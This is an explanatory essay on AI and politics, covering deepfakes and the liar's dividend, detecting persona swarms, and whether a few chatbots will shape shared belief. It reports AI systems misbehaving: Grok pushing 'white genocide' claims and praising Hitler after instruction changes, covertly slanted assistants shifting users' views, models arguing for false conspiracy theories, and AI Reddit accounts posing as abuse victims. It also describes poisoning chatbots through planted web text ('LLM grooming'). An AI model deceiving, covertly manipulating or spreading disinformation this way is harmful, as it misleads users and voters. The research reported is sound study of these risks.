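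When people had read about the scandal, claims that stressed uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and claims that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the other party became somewhat less hostile.

When people had watched a video, three of the four comparisons showed no effect from the claims. The exception was an experiment just after the 2022 US midterm elections, in which blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The claims also didn't reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing, though only about a quarter to a third of participants trusted the media to begin with.

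Another of the experiments suggests that the liar's dividend may owe little to AI. Claims of misinformation worked better than an apology, but their advantage over a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to make, was only 0.06 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. The researchers note, however, that plain denials may have become more believable now that people know about fakes.

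All these experiments took place before AI video became widely available. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) report an experiment from early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, while those who read the apology rated it at 2.97 and 3.01.

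That is a large difference, but the politicians who apologised had admitted what they had done. The deepfake claim made people more likely to think the video was fake, but this accounted for only about a sixth of its advantage over apologising. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so their experiment doesn't show that calling a video a deepfake is better than saying nothing.

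Denials can fail if people already distrust the person making them. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that footage of him was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that many people who responded did not believe him. Some brought up his reputation, and one told him that if he said something, he should be able to stand by it.

### Whether warnings do more harm than fakes

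If Chesney and Citron are right, people who warn the public about deepfakes are helping liars. The warnings might even do more damage than the deepfakes. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that experiments with 5,724 people in 2020 found little evidence that deepfakes were especially good at fooling voters. People mostly doubted scandals that made their own party look bad, whatever the evidence. AI video has improved greatly since then, so deepfakes may now be more deceptive.

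Warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt genuine material. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments in which people who learned about deepfakes were more likely to think the political videos they watched were fake, even when the videos were real, and did not get better at spotting manipulated ones.

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, found something similar with written news and images. They showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video about how people can use AI to make political disinformation. Everyone then judged eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made. Participants who had seen the video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake, and this applied to genuine items too. They were no better than the other participants at telling the two kinds apart.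 The effect was small, and when the researchers calculated each person's general tendency to answer "fake", the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

Lower trust isn't always bad. If fakes become more common, people should believe unfamiliar recordings a little less. The harm depends on whether people can still find, and do use, sources that deserve their trust.

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. About half took a quiz on telling AI-generated pictures from real ones and got only 28% of the answers right. The others answered questions about where pictures came from. Afterwards the quiz group was much more concerned about misinformation, and its trust in news outlets and social media, including Süddeutsche Zeitung, was about 0.05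 standard deviations lower than the other group's.

Yet they used the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by about 2.5% over the next three days compared with the other group, and after five months about a third fewer had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain that a fairly reliable source becomes more valuable when its competitors get worse, even if people trust it a little less. A follow-up survey in February 2026 found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation.

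So doubt doesn't have to lead people to give up on evidence. But 94% of these readers were already subscribers, and they rated their trust in the newspaper at about 2.9 out of 3. Someone who trusts no newspaper may react to the same doubt by believing a favourite celebrity or politician. Schroeder and colleagues expect something like this if AI posts flood social media. People and algorithms would rely on fame and follower counts to decide what to trust, and ordinary people would find it harder to be heard.

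### Detecting swarms, proving personhood and signing recordings

Platforms could look for groups of accounts that act together in ways that independent people almost never would. Nobody would need to decide which opinions are true. But real campaigners also coordinate, and even a good detector would make many mistakes. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 10,000 are personas, and its detector catches 90% of the personas but wrongly flags 2% of real people. The detector would flag 9,000 personas and 19,800 real people. More than two thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to real people, so banning every flagged account would silence genuine critics.

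Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms label suspicious posts and let users choose whether to hide them, with outside audits of the detectors. They want detection to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover. They don't expect it to stop swarms, since operators will train their personas to behave more like real campaigners.

Platforms could also require proof that each account belongs to a person. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes tools for doing this while protecting privacy. If each person could have only one account on the city forum, the operator would need 100 real people to supply the 100 fake supporters. AI could still write people's posts for them, but readers would no longer mistake one operator for 100 citizens. This remedy suits synthetic consensus but does nothing about fake recordings.

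It would also exclude some real people. Millions of people online have no identity documents, and face and fingerprint checks create privacy risks. Thieves can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if a government can find out who they are. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting people post anonymously after verification and periodically rechecking that the same person controls the account.

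A camera or publisher can attach a digital signature to a recording. The signature shows where the recording came from and a faker cannot forge it, so a politician could no longer plausibly dismiss a signed recording as a deepfake. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that this would make unsigned recordings less credible. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 recordings were genuine, and about 2% of those that passed the detector were fake. If 720 of the genuine recordings had signatures, the unsigned recordings would be the other 180 genuine ones and the 100 fakes. The detector would pass 171 of those genuine recordings and 20 of the fakes, so about 10% of the unsigned recordings that passed would be fake.

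This gives people a reason to sign their recordings, but not everyone can. A bystander who films police violence on an old phone might have no way to sign the video, and a whistleblower might remove a signature to avoid being traced. A signed recording can also still show a staged scene or have a caption with the wrong date.

Clear labels on particular videos may help viewers more than general warnings do. Weber, MacKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality*, showed 204 people videos of Joe Biden correctly labeled as real or fake. People later correctly recalled 93.8% of the fakes but only 84.2% of the real videos. Someone must also know whether a video is real before labeling it, which is hardest when the recording has just appeared and an election is a day away.

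Signatures and labels can back up a genuine recording, but it is harder for an innocent person to prove that a faked event never happened. Chesney and Citron thought companies might sell alibis by recording customers' whole lives, so that the customers could disprove any deepfake of themselves. Politicians might find this worth buying, but it would also record everyone they met.

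## The view that a few AI systems will supply what most people believe

Social media feeds show different posts to different people, and for years the usual worry was that this would split societies into groups that could not agree on facts. Chatbots could instead make people's beliefs more alike, if most people ask the same few models and each model gives everyone much the same answers. According to the Washington news site NOTUS, an Elon University poll found that 52% of Americans use language models.

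Some people who hold this view fear that whoever controls the models could control what people believe. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a widely shared concern that AI companies could change their chatbots' instructions or training to steer the beliefs of millions of users. Others hope that AI will repair institutions that have eroded because people cannot agree on what happened. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) considers the possibility that AI might give a society back "a shared factual foundation" if it is better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones.

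A model that nearly everyone uses, unlike a private companion chatbot, could also change what people expect of one another. If a shopkeeper reads in its answers that the currency is in trouble, she can assume her customers and suppliers are reading the same.

### How suppliers can steer the answers

The quickest way for a company to steer its chatbot is to change the system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users may mistake the effects of such a change for the model's own character.

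Post-training a chatbot to hold certain views leaves no written instruction that someone could leak, and it may not take much data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites research in which a small amount of ideologically slanted training data shifted a model's positions, even on topics the data did not cover.

Many chatbots search the web before answering, so companies also choose their chatbots' sources. Political operatives told NOTUS that Google's Gemini relies on videos from YouTube, which Google owns, and that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok relies on posts from his platform X. A chatbot could summarise its sources accurately and still mislead people if the company had picked sources that suited its own interests.

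Governments can pressure AI companies. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) notes that the Trump administration has used executive orders and federal purchasing to push developers away from what it calls "woke" AI.

None of this gives a supplier exact control. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models' responses to ten disputed wartime narratives, such as Russia's denial of atrocities at Bucha. Developers had adapted the models from the same base for different language communities. When tested in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly, the opposite of what one might expect.

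### Grok and "white genocide"

The best-known case of a supplier's instructions going wrong involves Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI that X users can call into public conversations. Early on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began writing about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, video games or the streaming service HBO Max. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok replied about attacks on white farmers.

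Musk had been making similar claims from his own account. The South African government strongly denies that any genocide is taking place. Newsday (2025) reported that nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that broke its policies. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. In February, it had blamed another employee for an instruction that made Grok censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

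Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject, according to SpaceDaily. Chatbots often invent explanations of their own behaviour, so the company's statement is better evidence of why it did so.

One employee thus changed, within hours, what a widely used chatbot told the public. But the change was so clumsy that users noticed almost at once. If the chatbot had discussed South Africa only when people asked about it, the change would have been much harder to detect.

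Later changes to Grok were closer to that. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could support. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. Days later, the company added an instruction that Grok's answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

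The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper measured the effect of these changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under successive prompts. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers. So the prompts did affect Grok's answers, though not always in the direction Musk seems to have wanted. Publishing the prompts also made such changes much easier to trace.

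### Text that outsiders plant

Models learn from text that other people wrote, so an outsider can influence a chatbot without its developer's help. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that a French government agency exposed the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of more than 190 sites in February 2024. The sites published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more for models to learn from than for people to read. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

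It is unclear how well the tactic works. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. NewsGuard had chosen claims that the network was promoting, and in some prompts it treated them as true or asked the chatbot to write propaganda. Alyukov's team thinks chatbots mostly cite Pravda when no reliable source has covered a question. If so, the network is most dangerous on obscure subjects, and ordinary reporting on them is part of the remedy.

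State media may have had more influence on AI systems without intending to. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a public collection of Chinese-language web text, of the kind companies use to train models, for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the collection and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that named particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of this text.

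The researchers then trained a small open model further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. When they asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, while the answer from the version with the most extra training was that China was a democracy.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which were which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the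 press was less free.

These last results are correlations, and only the companies know exactly what they train their models on. Still, the several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern. The newer models could also complete state-media phrases from memory far more often than the older ones.

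Political campaigns have begun to try something similar, mostly by publishing pages that a chatbot is likely to find when it searches. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Israel hired the firm of Brad Parscale, Trump's former campaign manager, whose team built nine websites for this purpose. The team found that chatbots were most likely to pick up tightly organised pages with solid sources and a factual tone. It says popular chatbots now use information from its sites, but it would not share data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in words taken from one of the sites, the answer cited none of the team's sites.

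In the United States, the liberal group American Bridge has published its research on Republican candidates in a form that chatbots can easily search. Another progressive group, Run for Something, built a tool that shows campaigns what chatbots say about their candidates, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). But six months before the 2026 midterm elections, most of the operatives who spoke to NOTUS had hardly started this kind of work, and one said nobody had "written that playbook yet". There is no good evidence so far that any of these campaigns changed votes.

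### Whether a slanted assistant changes its user's mind

A supplier that controls a chatbot's answers still has to influence the people who read them. Some of the clearest evidence that it could do this without readers noticing comes from writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a sentence as someone types.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards the assistant's side.

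A larger study in 2026 used more political subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. People who saw slanted suggestions moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a five-point scale, even if they did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice that their views had changed. One of the researchers told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

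*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, so they may have felt in charge, but they were choosing among ideas the assistant had given them. This is much like the chatbot that gives ten true facts for a higher minimum wage and none against it.

Chatbots can have a similar effect in conversation. Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly gave either a favourable or a balanced account. Those who got the favourable account were 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media afterwards, and 0.10 more positive three weeks later.

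In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and made sure people spent time on it. When the same team had a chatbot argue covertly about another policy during eight weeks of more ordinary use, the effect was only about 0.03 standard deviations. Becoming slightly keener on social media is also a much smaller change than coming to accept a stolen election. Those who are worried reply that even a small shift could matter if a single company moved a whole population in the same direction.

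### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments that support the hopeful camp. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which was prompted to change their minds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional or social needs and that evidence would do little to change them.

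To find out why the conversations worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 people and removed possible causes one at a time. In the first, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was about as large when the researchers

- told people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them (9.1 points);
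- presented the conversation as a debate (11.9);
- told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them (11.6);
- told it to keep its answers short (13.8).

It shrank to 3.8 points when they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument.

In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points. This suggests that people respond mainly to relevant evidence, and that they don't need to have a friendly relationship with the AI or believe it is neutral. The effect was larger among people who trusted AI more, but belief still fell by about 11 points among those with fairly low trust.

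The comparisons could not have detected differences smaller than about six or seven points, so friendliness or apparent neutrality might still help a little. Most people also kept believing their theory. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards it ended up leaning against it.

A model arguing against a well-known conspiracy theory can draw on decades of evidence, but institutions may need help most just after a shock, when nobody knows much. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested conversations with AI in the days after the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 and after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In experiments with 472 and 1,042 people, these conversations lowered belief in a conspiracy about the event by about 7 points compared with an unrelated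 chat. A list of the known facts lowered belief much less. After the Trump shooting, when there was little evidence to cite, the AI relied more on advising people not to jump to conclusions.

The lasting effects were less consistent. Two months later, people who had discussed the Trump shooting with the AI had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church, though general belief in conspiracies was 3 points lower. The conversations also did not increase trust in the official account of the Trump shooting, perhaps because officials had given hardly any account of it.

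### AI as mediator and fact-checker

People can accept the same facts and still disagree about what to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this problem, the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues in Science in 2024. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts several possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks the one that should have the widest support. The members criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

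In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and tended to agree more with one another afterwards. The researchers found that successful statements included minority objections as well as the majority view, and they got similar results in an online citizens' assembly.

The human mediators were other participants, though, so the experiments do not show that the AI is better than a professional mediator. The system also does not check whether what people write is true, so a group that shares a false belief could end up with a well-written statement of it. Whoever runs the system chooses the question and decides how to weigh people's preferences, which gives them considerable power in a real dispute.

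People already use AI to check facts in public. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a paper about fake sexual images on X, summarises earlier research on how people use Grok on the platform. An analysis of 41,000 public exchanges found that people mostly used it to look up information, check facts and argue. Other work found that Grok's verdicts agreed substantially with those of the AI search engine Perplexity and of Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. Corrections involving Grok were also associated with fewer personal attacks than corrections from people.

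That is encouraging, but a correct verdict does not necessarily help the reader. In 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues reported an experiment in which an early version of ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts were, on average, no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it gave an uncertain verdict. Another problem with using Grok to check claims for a whole platform is that xAI can change its instructions at any time.

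### The same method in reverse

If AI changes minds by offering what look like relevant facts, false claims might work too. Costello and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The average changes in belief, on a 100-point scale, were as follows.

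| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage when the AI was allowed to lie. In the first experiment, people even rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it. GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations despite its ordinary safeguards.

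The third row of the table contains the best evidence for the hopeful camp. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its power to mislead by about two thirds and hardly reduced its power to correct. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for the theory, it usually argued against it, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. A company that wants to build a model that resists orders to mislead can therefore do so.

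But accurate claims can still mislead. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief in the theories rose by 5 to 12 points, because the AI picked suggestive facts and left out the context. A fact-checker might find little to correct in such a conversation.

Two other results favour the truth. People who had talked to the AI arguing against the theory became much less willing to post in support of it, while those who had talked to the AI arguing for it became only slightly more willing, if at all. Perhaps people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of a false story. However, the posts were only a mock exercise.

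The researchers also found that a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, more than reversed the effect. In the first experiment, it left belief 6 points below where it had started. This works only if somebody provides the correction, and under capture, the company that misled people would also run the assistant they turned to for a second opinion.

### Agreement without accuracy

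Growing agreement doesn't show which camp is right, since beliefs would converge in both cases. Agreement can even make the average belief less accurate while making each person's belief more accurate. Suppose a bridge will cost 50 million dollars, but half the voters think it will cost 30 million and half think 70 million. Each voter is wrong by 20 million, but their average is exactly right. If they all then ask the same model and accept its estimate of 60 million, each voter is wrong by only 10 million, but so is the average, and no one has a different figure that might prompt somebody to check.

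Many political questions also have no correct answer to converge on. Evidence can disprove a conspiracy theory about a shooting, but it cannot settle how much a country should spend on pensions. If everyone came to share a model's view on pensions, their agreement would reflect the preferences the model got from its makers or its training data.

People may not share a source for long. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version made the corrections 28% less effective. Participants who read it argued back more, and only 22% gave up their misconception completely, compared with 34% of those who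 read no message.

This protects people against capture to some extent, since a supplier that openly took sides would lose influence over the other side. But it also weakens the hope of repair, because politicians can accuse an honest model of taking sides too. If people then choose chatbots by party, as many choose news channels, the premise that both camps share would be wrong.

### Audits and the law

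Outsiders can test a chatbot without the company's permission by asking it many questions and comparing the answers. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) did this with conspiracy theories. Most of the chatbots described the theories and called them conspiracy theories. Google's chatbot often declined to answer on political topics, while Grok's "fun mode" tended to present both sides and make light of serious subjects.

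An audit like this shows how a chatbot behaves but not whether anyone has recently changed its instructions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes detecting such changes by looking for statistical shifts in a model's answers on a chosen topic. The researchers tried the method on Grok 4's real system prompt and a copy they had altered to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and the results suggest it can work on long commercial prompts. The method needs an earlier set of answers for comparison, so it cannot detect a slant that was there from the start. Auditors also have to test each language separately, since the state-media research found different answers in Chinese and English.

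The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation. Under Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system that works on people below the level of awareness, or through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if it

- seriously distorts their behaviour, or aims to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made;
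- causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break this rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban would be hard to apply to a chatbot that secretly favours one candidate and mentions only true facts. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot had impaired voters' ability to decide and that changing one or more votes counted as significant harm. A shift of half a point on an opinion scale might not qualify, even if it affected millions of people.

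The Act also treats AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections or how people vote, but the duties for high-risk systems start later. A general-purpose chatbot has no such declared purpose, so a company that hid its chatbot's slant might avoid the label.

Other rules in the Act require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but not whose interests they serve. A company could comply by showing a notice on the screen while keeping its instructions to the chatbot secret.

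## The view that the danger is overstated

Most of the fears described so far depend on AI-made messages reaching many people and changing their minds. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, has argued since 2023 that this is much harder than it sounds. His co-authors include Sacha Altay, who studies misinformation, and Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who thinks people greatly overestimate how gullible others are.

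For a false story to do harm, somebody has to make it, and other people have to see it, believe it and act on it. AI makes the first step cheaper, but it was already cheap, so these sceptics expect little to change unless AI also helps with the later steps.

### Supply and demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so extra supply should make little difference. The web is already full of free false stories that hardly anybody reads, so there is little unmet demand for more. Most people get their news from a handful of well-known outlets, while a small, very active group reads most of the misinformation. People in this group have the same internet access as everyone else, but they tend to be strongly partisan or to distrust institutions, and they look for stories that suit them.

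The sceptics expect better fakes to change little. Photoshop has let people make convincing false pictures for decades, yet many still post a real photograph with a false caption, which is good enough for readers who already like the story.

How much extra false content people see depends on how they choose what to read. Suppose the adults of a town look at 200,000 posts a day between them, and 1 in 100 of all posts online is false. If they picked posts at random, they would see 2,000 false ones a day, and a tenfold increase in false posts would raise this to about 18,000. If they read only posts from newspapers and friends they already follow, and those sources went on posting the same things, the increase would not change how many false posts they see. Real feeds fall in between, since algorithms also show people posts by strangers.

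AI can also help journalists make accurate news more appealing. The 2023 paper estimates that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to outweigh this benefit, because people read so little misinformation. If 95 of every 100 stories a person reads are reliable, a 1% increase in how convincing those are offsets a 19% increase for the other five. But the estimate treats all stories as equally important. A false report on election night that officials have stopped the count could do harm that a hundred accurate weather reports would not undo.

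A more serious problem is that the argument was designed for posts and articles, which people may never see, while chatbot users read the answers to questions they have asked. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper about elections, Simon and Altay (2025) cite surveys in which the share of people getting news from generative AI rose from 5% in 2024 to 7% in 2025, and they expect it to keep rising. They reply that a wrong answer from a chatbot is much like one from a friend or colleague, which people hear all the time without changing their politics. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but a company that slanted its chatbot would push all its users in the same direction, unlike friends, whose mistakes vary.

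### What political campaigns achieve

Sceptics base their doubts about persuasion largely on research on American elections, in which parties and interest groups have spent heavily to try to change votes. The 2024 cycle cost more than $15 billion.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 49 field experiments on real campaigns. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare whom the contacted and uncontacted voters support. Forty of the experiments already existed, but many were too small to give precise estimates. Kalla and Broockman added nine of their own, mostly on door-to-door canvassing in 2015 and 2016, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold.

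Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections, both in 40 older experiments and in nine new ones. Their best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, though they had less evidence on it.

Their explanation is that by election day, most voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember and can infer most of the rest from the party label. The timing of the effects fits this explanation. Campaigns that contacted voters many months ahead often changed their minds, but the effect faded before the election, and the same methods usually failed close to the vote. Contact also had some effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label.

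In another exception, the canvassing group Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than ordinary targeting would have. Few campaigns could afford such experiments at the time, but AI could make them much cheaper.

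In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck supplied much of the missing evidence on advertising. Almost every week during the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed people either current campaign advertisements or an unrelated one, then asked about the candidates. They tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by less than one percentage point. The effect hardly varied with who had paid for the advertisement, whether it attacked or praised a candidate, or which party the viewer supported. If some kinds of message worked far better than others, these experiments should have shown signs of it, although 49 advertisements are a tiny sample of what AI could write.

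Repetition doesn't seem to help much either. Simon and Altay cite an experiment that targeted about 1.7 million persuadable voters with an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months. It found only small effects on turnout.

### Conversations and close elections

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. Joshua Kalla himself helped run the best test of whether this matters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot, watch a 30-to-60-second political video, or watch something unrelated. The chatbots and the video both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents.

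The chatbots raised support for this by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video that the researchers had tested in an earlier study. That study used an older model and found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. On these two issues, the newer chatbots were about 1.5 and 2.3 times as persuasive as the video advertisements, so sceptics can't simply assume that AI will perform like older campaign methods.

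The video result also shows how much the setting matters. Its effect of 13.5 points is far larger than anything Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found for candidates, but participants gave their opinions straight after watching and were asked about a policy, not which party to vote for. If an advertisement's effect on votes is close to zero just before a general election, a chatbot twice as effective would still change very little. However, Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, mentions a study during campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland in which chatbots shifted preferences between candidates more than video advertisements usually do.

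Even a small effect could decide a close election. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign in the 2026 midterms got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of a million voters to talk to its chatbot, and 3 in 100 of those switch to its side. Those 600 people would change the margin by 1,200 votes, or 0.12 percentage points. That would have been more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

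Few elections are close enough for a small shift in votes to change the result, and in those that are, rain or a confusing ballot paper can also change it. Both sides can use chatbots. Changing who wins doesn't necessarily undermine elections either, since parties are supposed to win votes by persuading people. AI persuasion would be closer to capturing elections if only one side had access to the best persuaders, or if they worked by concealing whom they served.

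Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving of between a quarter and about a half is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing a message, because a campaign still has to get people's attention. The same researchers also thought that traditional methods were still much easier to use on a large scale.

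### Whether people trust strangers

The sceptics also think people are wary of unfamiliar sources. Simon and Altay point to an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are generally good at telling true news from false. When they get it wrong, they are more likely to reject true news than to accept false news.

Whether people believe a claim also depends on who makes it. People tend to believe claims more after hearing them several times, but when researchers repeated false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans believed them more and Democrats believed them less. Simon and Altay argue that a low-quality phone video shared by the BBC would have much more influence than a perfect video from an unknown account. AI can improve the video, but they think it can do little to make the account more trustworthy.

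An experiment on Reddit suggests otherwise. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The AI had no reputation to draw on, so it invented people whom readers would have reason to believe. Some of the accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse victims, or a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The AI accounts seem to have been more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users (Linch, 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*).

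The forum was an unusually easy place to do this because its members had asked for counterarguments. Linch still thinks AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's, because AI has so little visible influence outside experiments.

Chatbots may also become trusted sources. Simon and Altay cite a survey in which only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news, but they expect more people to trust it as it becomes more accurate.

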